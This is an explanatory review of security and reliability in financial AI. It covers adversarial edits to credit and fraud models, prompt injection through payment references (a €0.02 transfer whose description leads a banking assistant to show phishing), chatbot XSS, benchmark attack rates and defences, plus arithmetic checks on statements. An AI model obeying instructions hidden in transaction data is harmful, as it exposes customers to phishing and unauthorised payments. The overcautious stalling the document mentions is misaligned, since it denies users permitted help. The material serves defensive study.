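A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attacker lowers the loan to 9,500 without changing the instalment, the record is invalid, because the instalment should now be 315.54. Ordinary software could reject the record before it reached the model.

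The table gives the number of valid records that changed a prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Attack method | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repair the record after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair it, and change only fields within reach | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On loans, discarding invalid records at the end of the test would make the model look nearly safe, but an attacker who followed the rules from the start could change the prediction for roughly one loan in ten. On the simulated card payments, the attack that ignored the rules ruined the model's score, but none of the altered records that changed a prediction were valid.

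On loans, the attacker with less freedom succeeded more often because its altered records were more often valid. With repair alone, only 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in all. The more limited attacker changed almost exactly as many. Borrowers control fields that the model relies on, such as the loan amount and their stated income, so losing access to credit-bureau data didn't reduce the number of changed predictions, and it kept the attacker from breaking other rules. The online-payments model relied more on internal data that a fraudster can't reach, so the limit nearly stopped the attack.

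Even in the most realistic version, Zeng and colleagues did not test a fraudster who buys from a different kind of shop. A field could move only a tenth of the way from one category to another, so the repair step always restored the original category.

As with the instalment rule, a running-balance check can catch an edited PDF whose balances don't add up, but it can't detect an attack by a borrower who makes real payments, because the bank calculates those balances correctly.

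### Instructions in a payment reference

An indirect prompt injection needs only one field that the model will read. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by the security company Blue41, in which a transfer of €0.02 was enough. The text took this path:

1. The tester sent €0.02 to a customer's account, with instructions for the model in the payment description.
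2. The customer opened the banking app and asked the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The assistant retrieved the transactions and passed them, including the description, to a language model.
4. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer a phishing message, presented as a request from the bank to confirm their identity again.

In this controlled demonstration, the tester needed no access to the customer's phone or password, and the customer did nothing unusual. The message appeared in the bank's app and could mention real transactions, which would make it more convincing than a phishing email.

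The bank already had filters, but according to Blue41, they missed the text because it looked harmless on its own. It lacked the stock phrases of a typical injection, resembled ordinary payment data and became dangerous only when the model read it while composing an answer. A filter can't block everything that looks strange, because genuine descriptions are often cryptic.

Blue41 and the bank discussed several fixes:

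- Keep payment descriptions from the model unless the question requires them.
- Separate retrieved data clearly from instructions.
- Restrict the links that the assistant can show.
- Monitor the assistant for unusual answers.

They then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability, though Blue41 doesn't specify which fixes the bank adopted. The first fix would protect a customer who asks for an account balance, but not one who asks for a list of transactions, because the list needs the descriptions. Restricting links limits the harm even when an attack manipulates the model.

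Blue41 sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that filters are insufficient. It also doesn't report a success rate or how many attempts the attack took.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) provides some independent support. It reports a different flaw, in the chatbot of the company's own business bank. The chatbot sent its answers to the customer's browser as web code instead of plain text, so an attacker who got the right text into an answer could run a program in the browser with the customer's login. This is an old kind of web attack called cross-site scripting.

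The researchers tried to deliver the text through payment references. European transfers limit a reference to 140 characters and ban the symbols that web code needs. Neither restriction was reliable protection, because the researchers could split the text across two one-cent payments and the model could restore the missing symbols. However, they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's question, partly to avoid sending many test payments through a live bank, so the demonstration doesn't prove that the payments alone would have worked.

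The bank fixed the flaw two days after the report, and its chatbot now appears to send answers as plain text. Plain text stops the browser from running the program even if the model is fooled, but it wouldn't stop a phishing message written in ordinary words.

Cryptocurrency payments have a similar weakness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents that trade and pay, lists transaction memos among the fields that can carry injected instructions.

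### Success rates in simulated banking

Most researchers use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) to measure how often these attacks succeed. It is a set of simulated environments in which a model uses software tools on a user's behalf. The banking environment has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal gives 144 tests. A user might ask the model to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send money to another account. The attacker's text sits in data that the tools return, and a program then checks the accounts to see whether the model carried out the attacker's goal.

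In 2024, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of tests across all four environments, which covered banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. Some weaker models were safer only because they were less capable. Fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded against Command R+, but it also completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) later reused the banking environment to study attacks that leak a customer's personal data.

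AgentDojo's standard attack message is too long for a European payment reference, which is limited to 140 characters. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest adding limits on length and format to make the attacks more realistic. A payment may give an attacker one advantage over a web page, because the sender usually knows the recipient's name. In AgentDojo's tests, addressing the user by the wrong name cut the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 23.2%, while using the right name barely raised it.

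In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran the banking tasks on 13 models. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 144 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6% | 144 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.5% | 144 |
| Mistral Small | 33.3% | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.2% | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 45 |
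| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.8% | 45 |

The rates in the table come from attack text that Sakib and colleagues put in the output of a tool the attacker controls, not in a payment description. When they put the same text in the description that tells the model what the tool does, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 18.1% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 77.8%, while GPT-4.1's fell to 8.9%. An attacker can't change a tool description by sending a payment, so the rates in the table are the better guide to attacks through payments. The tool-description rates matter to a bank that connects its assistant to tools from outside suppliers.

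*aiAuthZ* (2026) found no successful attacks in 20 banking tests each on Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With so few tests, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The attack also disrupted the users' own tasks. While the injected text was present, Fable 5 completed none of them and Gemini 3 Flash completed 60%. A model that stopped work whenever it noticed an injection would produce this result. In a real app, the same behavior could let a stranger disable a customer's assistant by sending a tiny payment.

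An attack success rate of zero can also mean that a model took few actions. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions, but that the model often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers had to tell it not to ask for clarification before they could test its resistance properly.

Fixed attack messages make defences look better than they are. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise the attack text based on which versions worked, in banking and five other settings. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognize injections, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that stopped all or nearly all of the fixed attacks on that model, only Progent, which restricts what the agent may do with its tools,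 remained effective against the revised ones.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the customer's request was vague. A request to pay 1,100.00 to a named landlord leaves little for an attacker to alter. But if the customer asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's letter says, they are telling the model to take instructions from the data.

A borrower can also address a lender's model directly. *FinVault* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested ten models as financial agents with 856 attacks, a quarter of which were prompt injections. The rest tried to get the model to break rules by other means, such as role-play or posing as an authority. In credit and lending, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 2.7% for two Claude models to 41.3% for Qwen3-Max. In payments, the range was 6.2% to 41.1%.

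The average success rates understate what a persistent attacker could do. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 7.4% of the time, but at least one of the eight techniques worked on 20.6% of the weaknesses Yang and colleagues built into the scenarios. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average was slightly lower (6.7%) but the share of weaknesses exploited was higher (26.2%).

### The cost of blocking injections

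Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on the banking tasks with three models. The first repeats the user's request to remind the model of its task. The second uses delimiters to mark where outside data begins and ends. The third is a tool filter, which makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, so an injection can't make it use the others.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
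|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeated request | 10.4% | 72.9% |
| Delimiters | 17.4% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 27.1% |

*The Same Zero* (2026) found almost the same trade-off with a DeepSeek model on the full set of banking tasks. The tool filter stopped every attack, but the model completed only 25.0% of the tasks. A more strongly worded prompt let 1.9% of attacks through, and the model completed 87.7% of the tasks. The same prompt had stopped every attack in the researchers' own test environment, so a defence that stops every attack in one test may not do so in another.

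The tool filter also can't block attacks that need only the tools required for the user's task. If a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, the model needs access to the payment tool, so an injected instruction could lead it to make a different payment. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the user's task required all the tools needed for the attack in 17% of their tests.

A list of approved payees would close part of this gap. *aiAuthZ* tested such a list, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% on both models because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. No attack had succeeded against either model without the list, so the list could not improve security in this test. A bank could ask the customer to confirm new payees instead of blocking them.

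None of these tool restrictions would have prevented the phishing message in Blue41's test, because the attack only required the assistant to read transactions and write an answer, as it did for every customer.

### Changes meant to flip a score

A dishonest borrower who wants a model to misjudge the risk of a loan does not need to insert instructions into the transaction records. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked neural networks that read a customer's transactions in order. These networks were not language models in the present sense. Each transaction consisted of a merchant category, an amount and a time, with no written description.

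Fursov and colleagues assumed that a customer can't rewrite past transactions but can add new ones at the end. The attacker couldn't see the lender's model, and instead trained a substitute on separate data and used it to pick purchases likely to change the prediction. On a dataset for predicting loan defaults, where logs averaged 268 transactions, the most effective version of the attack added six transactions and changed 56% of predictions.

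The result depended on how closely the substitute resembled the real model. The same method flipped 86% of predictions when the attacker had the real model, but 36% when the substitute had a different design. A lender that keeps its model's design secret therefore gains some protection, but not enough to rely on.

These figures overstate a borrower's gain because they count predictions flipped in either direction. Some of the added purchases must have made a reliable customer look like a defaulter. Fursov and colleagues write that changing about two transactions fools a model at least 80% of the time. In their tests without access to the real model, this was true for only one of four datasets, the one used to predict customers' ages.

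In a test on another age dataset, raising the limit on an added purchase from 300 to 100,000 made no consistent difference to the attack's success. The model relied mostly on the merchant category, so a cheap purchase at the right kind of shop worked about as well as an expensive one.

Loan descriptions are even easier to change. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that predict default from what borrowers write on peer-to-peer lending sites, where individuals lend to each other. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, so they are the closest to today's language models of the scoring systems discussed here. Schwab and Kriebel found that small wording changes that preserved the meaning could substantially alter the models' outputs, which would lead lenders to charge the wrong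 interest.

A test of sentiment models, which judge whether financial news is good or bad, gives an idea of how large such effects can be, though these models don't assess credit. In *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen reports that rewording meant to preserve meaning changed 30% of the predictions by FinBERT and 22% of those by FinGPT, a larger finance model, on a standard set of sentences. On two other sets, it changed 54% and 50% of FinBERT's predictions. The same language model reworded the sentences and checked that their meaning had stayed the same, so it may have missed changes in meaning that justified some of the new predictions.

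Borrowers can have honest reasons for rewording an application. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, had people assess loan applications and found that ChatGPT significantly improved the writing and the impression it made. A borrower who asks for help with grammar might therefore change their score by accident, and a lender couldn't tell this from an attack.

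### Attack rules and the choice of model

Which model a lender finds most robust may depend on how it tests them. Zeng and colleagues compared a neural network, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees and is common in lending) and an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two and logistic regression. The attack in this comparison needed only the models' outputs.

The models' scores are PR-AUC values, which measure how well a model ranks real frauds or defaults above other cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data. The table gives the score with the rules ignored, then the score after discarding invalid records.

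| Data | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.109, then 0.432 | 0.037, then 0.548 | 0.063, then 0.516 |
| Loans | 0.121, then 0.305 | 0.179, then 0.360 | 0.139, then 0.367 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.003, then 0.625 | 0.109, then 0.678 | 0.074, then 0.507 |

For online payments, the neural network starts first and XGBoost last, and then they swap places. For loans, the ensemble narrowly overtakes XGBoost. For simulated card payments, XGBoost stays first, but the neural network and the ensemble swap places.

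The scores after filtering are weak evidence of robustness, however, because discarding invalid records removed almost the whole attack. The neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores on untouched records in all three datasets. The second ranking therefore mainly shows which model is most accurate without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run this attack with repaired records and limited access, so it is still unclear which model would best withstand a realistic fraudster.

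### Adversarial training

The most common defence for scoring models is adversarial training, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data. The table shows how much accuracy it recovered in neural networks that aren't language models. The first three rows use PR-AUC under Zeng and colleagues' most realistic attack. The last row, from *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), uses AUROC, the measure from the Malaysian lending study, on which guessing scores 0.5.

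| Data | Untouched records | Attacked | Attacked, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Credit default (Baviskar) | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.666 |

The attack on loans pushed the model's score below that of a random ranking, which would have been around 0.20 because about 20% of the loans defaulted. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to slightly above the undefended model's score on untouched loans. On simulated card payments, adversarial training recovered about 60% of the score lost to the attack.

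Adversarial training regained only about a ninth of the lost AUROC, though Baviskar describes the recovery as substantial. The training did more for calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates. The average error in predicted rates rose from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points under attack, then fell to about 3 after training.

Baviskar also reports that the attack raised the expected loss on the loans by about 5%, but this figure doesn't estimate what fraud would cost a bank. The formula for expected loss multiplies each loan by its probability of default, so if those probabilities came from the model, the rise means that borrowers looked riskier on average. A real applicant would only try to look safer, whereas the attack pushed every prediction towards the wrong answer, including those for reliable borrowers.

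Adversarial training works best against the attack used in training. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same method and the same limit on changes, which favours the defence. Fursov and colleagues found that, for most of their attacks, training a model on about 15,000 examples altered by an attack made it robust to that attack. An attack that drew replacement transactions from a model of normal spending still worked to some extent.

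Schwab and Kriebel report that adversarial training made their text models more robust without reducing accuracy. They also tried representing the borrower's text by its topics instead of its exact words, which gave more stable results. This would lose some detail, but replacing a word with a synonym would affect the model's output less.

Simpler defences did poorly in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Clipping extreme values to within three standard deviations of the average didn't help on loans, and it lowered the scores from 0.412 to 0.367 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.326 on simulated card payments. The attack changed each figure only slightly, so it didn't depend on extreme values.

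Another option is to detect the attack and send the record to a person. Fursov and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish real transaction logs from attacked ones. On the default data, it was right at least 98.8% of the time when the attacker added purchases to the end of the log. The most effective attack chose from a small set of merchant categories, most of which the customer had never used, so its additions stood out. The detector was trained on examples of the same attacks, and a more careful attacker might choose more typical purchases.

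When the attacker had replaced earlier transactions with plausible ones, the detector was right only 42.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A borrower can't replace transactions in the bank's own records, but could do so by editing a PDF.

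## Finding errors in a damaged record

Ordinary software can check a bank statement that has a running balance, without help from a language model. In each row, the printed balance b must equal the previous balance plus the amount a:

$$b_i = b_{i-1} + a_i$$

When a row fails, the most useful figure is the gap between the printed balance and the one the row should produce:

$$g_i = b_i - (b_{i-1} + a_i)$$

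### Reading the gaps

The example statement has five transactions, so it gives five equations, and all five gaps are zero. Different kinds of damage leave different gaps.

| Damage | Example | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Misread amount | Energy read as -84.60 | -10.00 in the energy row |
| Misread balance in mid-statement | Balance after rent read as 2,650.00 | +100.00 in the rent row, -100.00 in the Greenleaf row |
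| Misread closing balance | Read as 7,436.92 | +5,000.00 in the energy row |
| Lost row | Rent row missing | -1,100.00 in the Greenleaf row |
| Repeated row | Energy row appears twice | +94.60 in the second copy |
| Lost minus sign | Rent read as +1,100.00 | -2,200.00 in the rent row |

An amount appears in only one equation, so misreading it breaks only that one. A balance in the middle of the statement appears in two equations, as the result of one row and the starting point of the next, so misreading it leaves two gaps of equal size and opposite sign. The opening and closing balances each appear in one equation, so a misread closing balance looks just like a misread amount in the last row.

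A lost row leaves a gap equal to its amount, because the balances still include the missing payment. But the same gap of -1,100.00 would appear if the Greenleaf payment had really been 1,118.50 and the extractor had dropped the first two digits. The gap shows where to look and the amount involved, but somebody may have to check the original page to find out what happened.

Losing the last row, here the energy payment, leaves no gap at all. To catch this, the software needs the closing balance from another part of the statement, such as a summary box. Trivedi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *TabSniper*, describe a system for reading bank statements at American Express that makes this comparison:

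$$\text{opening balance} - \text{total debits} + \text{total credits} - \text{closing balance}$$

For the example statement, this is 1,200.00 − 1,213.10 + 2,450.02 − 2,436.92, which equals zero. When the result is zero, the system treats every transaction as correctly extracted. This check also works on statements without a balance column, since the only balances it needs are the opening and closing ones.

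However, it misses errors that the row-by-row check would catch. If the software reads the Greenleaf payment as 28.50 instead of 18.50, and the energy payment as 84.60 instead of 94.60, total debits are still 1,213.10 and the result is still zero. The row-by-row check would find a gap of 10.00 in each of the two rows. Trivedi and colleagues don't report how many statements passed their check, or how many of those contained an error.

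### Errors that leave no gap

The equation doesn't include dates or descriptions, so checking the balances can't reveal a wrong payment date or a missing letter in "GREENLEAF".

Two errors in the same row can also cancel out. If the software reads the energy payment as 84.60 and the closing balance as 2,446.92, the last equation still holds. Unrelated misreadings would rarely cancel out like this, but the cheque tests suggested that a model may adjust one figure to agree with another.

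Every equation also still holds if every figure is multiplied by the same factor, as happens when all the decimal points are lost, or if the same sum is added to every balance. A borrower who edits a PDF could add 5,000.00 to every balance, from an opening balance of 6,200.00 to a closing balance of 7,436.92, without creating a gap. Comparing the opening balance with the previous month's closing balance would expose the change, unless the borrower had edited that statement too.

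Some checkers miss errors because they allow for rounding. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes a checker for invoices and similar documents that allows the two sides of an equation to differ by up to 0.5%. This is reasonable for invoices, which may round the tax on each line. On the example statement, 0.5% of the closing balance is about 12.18, so the same tolerance would miss a 10.00 error in the energy payment. Bank balances are exact to the penny, so they need no tolerance.

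The invoice checker also skips any equation with a missing value, so a document that fails when the extractor misreads a figure may pass when the extractor omits that figure. A lender using such a checker should record how many equations the checker tested as well as how many failed.

A check can fail even when the software has read the page correctly. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, notes that the original document may be inconsistent or follow a different convention. Some banks, for example, list the newest transaction first, and the equation then fails in almost every row unless the software reverses the order. Lonkar recommends reporting the result of an arithmetic check separately from the extracted values, so that a coincidental match doesn't hide a figure with no support on the page.

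Comparing a statement with a separate record can catch errors that checking the statement's arithmetic can't. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) compared figures extracted from customer statements with a company's internal records. It found six mismatches, two each in minimum payments, due dates and balances, and auditors confirmed all six. The auditors reviewed only the mismatches, so the result doesn't show whether the system missed other errors. A lender would need access to another bank's records to check that bank's statements this way.

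A record may contain other relationships that software can test. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a system for investment statements that checks whether each holding's value equals its quantity times its price. A person then checks whether the holdings in each account add up to the total on the statement before any data goes into the portfolio.

### Column totals in a state budget

Many financial documents have no running balance but do have totals. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used totals to check data from the 2020–21 finances of the Indian state of Karnataka. The documents fill seven volumes and 1,054 pages, and some tables run across many pages. The researchers converted each page to an image and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the tables, giving it the previous page's data so that it could continue a table from one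 page to the next.

They had no correct copy of the data to compare with, so they used two arithmetic checks. The first adds up the most detailed spending items and compares the sum with the printed total for their group. The second compares totals that appear in two different tables. Adding up the results for all seven volumes gives these figures:

| Check | Number of checks | Passed | Pass rate |
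|---|---|---|---|
| Items add up to their total | 1,634 | 1,304 | 79.8% |
| Same total in two tables | 677 | 648 | 95.7% |
| Both | 2,311 | 1,952 | 84.5% |

The first check passes less often, partly because it depends on more figures. A single misread item makes it fail, whereas the second check compares only the totals.

The checks are useful mainly because they locate the errors. The report gives the page and row of each of the 359 failures and shows which columns disagree. In one failure on page 3 of the first volume, the sums matched in two of the four columns, so a reviewer would need to reread only the other two.

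The pass rate can understate accuracy, because one misread figure, possibly the total itself, can make a sum of otherwise correct figures fail. It can also overstate accuracy, because a sum can pass when errors cancel out or correct amounts have the wrong labels. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the hierarchy of headings in different tables, ignoring the numbers. Depending on the volume, 74% to 97% of the hierarchies matched exactly.

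### Asking models to find the errors

Arithmetic checks work only if someone has specified which figures should agree. A language model might be able to work this out from its knowledge of accounting. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this with the annual accounts of 43 large US companies. Each company's accounts were shortened to a balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, with an average of 37 figures for the current year.

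A program then altered one figure at a time, by between 0.5% and 25%. Some changes broke a sum within one statement. Others broke a rule linking two statements, such as the rule that net income must be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement, or made one year's figures inconsistent with the next year's. The full set has 1,985 cases, and the models received a sample of 108. Panda excluded three of these because the altered figure wasn't visible to the model, which left 43 clean cases and 62 with an error.

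Every model received the same checklist of relationships to test step by step and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. The table gives the results of all 14 complete runs and of a program that applied 15 fixed rules.

| System | Errors found (recall) | Clean accounts flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; DeepSeek V3.2; GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5; MiniMax M2.5 (each) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
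| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0.0% |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. Seven of those nine answered "error" every time, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they could detect errors. Their accuracy was 59%, because 62 of the 105 cases contained an error.

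Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to classify every case correctly. Two later Claude models flagged every case, although Panda ran them with their default settings, which may have differed from the older model's. A lender would therefore need to retest a checker after changing its model or settings.

Part of Claude Sonnet 4's success came from a flaw in the test. The program that planted the errors didn't round the altered figures. In accounts that otherwise gave whole millions, it changed 532 to 534.66, and the decimals revealed the error. The model cited such decimals in some of its explanations, but in others it actually compared figures, such as net income on two statements.

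Panda then rounded the altered figures and repeated the test. Claude Sonnet 4 still raised no false alarms, but its recall fell to 79.0%, or 49 of the 62 errors. Qwen 3 235B's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda tested the other models only on unrounded figures, so the table probably overstates how well some of them would find realistic errors.

### Fifteen rules and thirty

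The program found 52.8% of the errors in the full set because its rules covered only some of the figures. It found every error in the links between statements, which it had explicit rules for, but only 31.0% of arithmetic errors and 14.2% of errors between years.

When the program allowed almost no tolerance, the size of an error had little effect on whether the program caught it, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure. Recall fell to 38.6% when the program allowed a difference of 1%, and to 21.5% when it allowed 5%.

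It raised no false alarms because Panda had prepared the clean accounts so that all 15 rules held exactly. For instance, when a company didn't report total liabilities separately, Panda calculated them by subtracting equity from total assets. The rule that assets equal liabilities plus equity could never fail on those accounts, but it might fail on figures taken directly from a filing.

Extending the program to 30 rules raised both its recall and its false positive rate to 100%. Some of the extra rules assumed relationships that don't hold in shortened accounts. One required capital expenditure to equal all the cash used for investing, which ignores money spent on acquisitions or received from selling investments. On clean accounts, the two figures could differ by more than 1,000%.

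### Unlisted items taken for errors

The models that flagged clean accounts often made the same mistake as the 30-rule program. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, money owed by customers and inventory, and got $18.2 billion. It reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that the shortened balance sheet didn't list, such as prepaid expenses.

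GPT-4.1's addition was correct. Panda read the explanations for all 41 of the model's false alarms and found that 39 described a real difference that wasn't an error. A calculator would only have shown the same difference. The model cleared only two companies, UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible figures happened to nearly add up.

The prompt may have caused many of these false alarms. Its checklist included checking whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets. In most shortened balance sheets they don't, so a model that followed the instructions would find a mismatch. The prompt warned about rounding but not about unlisted items. Panda acknowledges this problem and has written a version that adds the missing warning, but hasn't tested it.

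Two results suggest that the checklist doesn't fully explain the false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 received it too and raised none. MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean set of accounts even without the checklist, though it was the only model Panda tested that way. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases, models asked to look for missing facts similarly flagged most of the complete cases.

These false positive rates are a poor guide to model performance on bank statements. A complete statement lists every transaction that changed the balance, so its rows should add up exactly. The Cisco problem would return if a model received only part of the statement, such as the payments above 100.00 or the pages selected by a search tool. The balances would then seem to jump between rows, and the model would need to allow for rows left out on purpose.

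### How many alarms are right

A checker's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of records that contain an error, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 2% of a lender's records contain an error. A checker with GPT-4.1's scores would be right in about 2% of its alarms:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.953} \approx 0.021$$

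Claude Sonnet 4's result is harder to convert, because a false positive rate of zero on 43 clean cases doesn't prove the true rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval extends to 8.2%. If the true rate were 8.2%, with a recall of 79%, about 16% of the alarms would be correct. The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 records, 20 of which contain an error.

| Checker | Damaged records flagged | Clean records flagged | Alarms that are right |
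|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 100%, false positive rate 95.3% | 20 | 934 | 2% |
| Recall 79%, false positive rate 8.2% | 16 | 80 | 16% |
| Recall 79%, false positive rate 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

GPT-4.1's published precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was 60.2%. The figure is that high because 59% of the test cases contained an error, so a lender with few damaged records can't rely on it.

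The third row of the table shows how much a lower false positive rate would help, but proving such a rate takes many clean records. Lonkar gives a formula for the number n of cases that a tester needs, without a single mistake, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than η:

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\eta)}$$

A rate of 1% requires 299 clean records, about seven times as many as Panda had, and a rate of 0.1% requires about 2,995. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so hundreds of statements with the same bank's layout would provide less evidence than the same number of independent statements.

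*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) reports counts from a test in which only 50 of 5,000 entries from a simulated company ledger were anomalous. The anomalous entries were suspicious rather than damaged, but the arithmetic of false alarms is the same. The paper compares language models with the rule-based tests that auditors use and with Isolation Forest, a standard statistical method for finding unusual data.

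| Method | Anomalies found (of 50) | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | 5.0% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 9.7% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 22.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42.4% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80.0% |

The last column comes from the published counts. Kadir and colleagues report a precision of 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but this appears to be the average of its precision on anomalies and its perfect precision on normal entries. An auditor who read 0.55 as the share of alarms that were real anomalies would expect more than five times as many as there were.

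A larger model wasn't necessarily better, since Mistral Small raised 59 times as many false alarms as the smaller Mistral 8B. The models also relied on help from Isolation Forest. In a separate test on a real ledger, removing its verdict on each entry from the prompt raised Gemma 7B's false alarms from 32 to 1,973. However, that ledger had no confirmed labels, so the researchers used the rule-based tests to decide which entries counted as anomalous.

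Whether to act on an alarm depends on what a review costs. Lonkar compares the expected loss from accepting a figure with the expected loss from sending it to a person. If q is the probability that the figure is correct, L the loss from accepting a wrong one, c the cost of the review and h the probability that the figure is still wrong afterwards, a review is worthwhile when:

$$q < 1 - h - \frac{c}{L}$$

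Suppose a wrong record costs a lender 100, a review costs 5, and 1% of reviewed records are still wrong. Reviewing a record saves money on average when the chance that it is correct is below 94%. After an alarm from the 16% checker, that chance is about 84%, so the lender should review the record. After an alarm from the 2% checker, it is about 98%, the same as before the alarm, so a review would cost more than it saves.

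### Knowing that an error exists and finding it

If a checker reports only that a record contains an error, a person must search the whole record to find it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, tested error detection and error location separately. They took 371 tables from the accounts of large US companies and had GPT-4 write transactions that would produce the figures in each table. GPT-4 then inserted errors in the tables by deleting a row, changing an amount, adding a false row or moving a row to the wrong category.

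GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 received the transactions and a table. Both correctly judged every time whether the table contained an error. They did much worse on the later steps of an audit.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, one error | GPT-4, one error | GPT-3.5 Turbo, several errors | GPT-4, several errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that there is an error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 76.4% | 89.9% | 48.2% | 75.2% |
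| Find the wrong entry | 41.8% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 58.7% |
| Cite the right accounting standard | 13.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 19.3% |
| Complete every step | 2.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The perfect detection scores look inconsistent with the false alarms in Panda's test, where newer models did far worse. One likely reason is that the transactions explained every figure in the table, so a model didn't have to guess whether an unlisted item accounted for a difference. The task may also have been unusually easy because GPT-4 wrote both the transactions and the errors.

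Wang and colleagues conclude that models are safe as a first step in checking tables because they don't create extra work through false alarms. That conclusion may hold when a complete second record is available, but Wang and colleagues don't state how many correct tables they tested. Panda's results show that the conclusion fails for shortened accounts.

Giving a model a single rule to apply also makes the task easier. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on company accounts from 2024 filings and used programs to determine whether each accounting rule held. Models did well when asked about one stated rule, but much worse when they had to identify which of several rules a record broke or find several violations at once. In most of their mistakes, the models missed a violation or attributed it to the wrong place.

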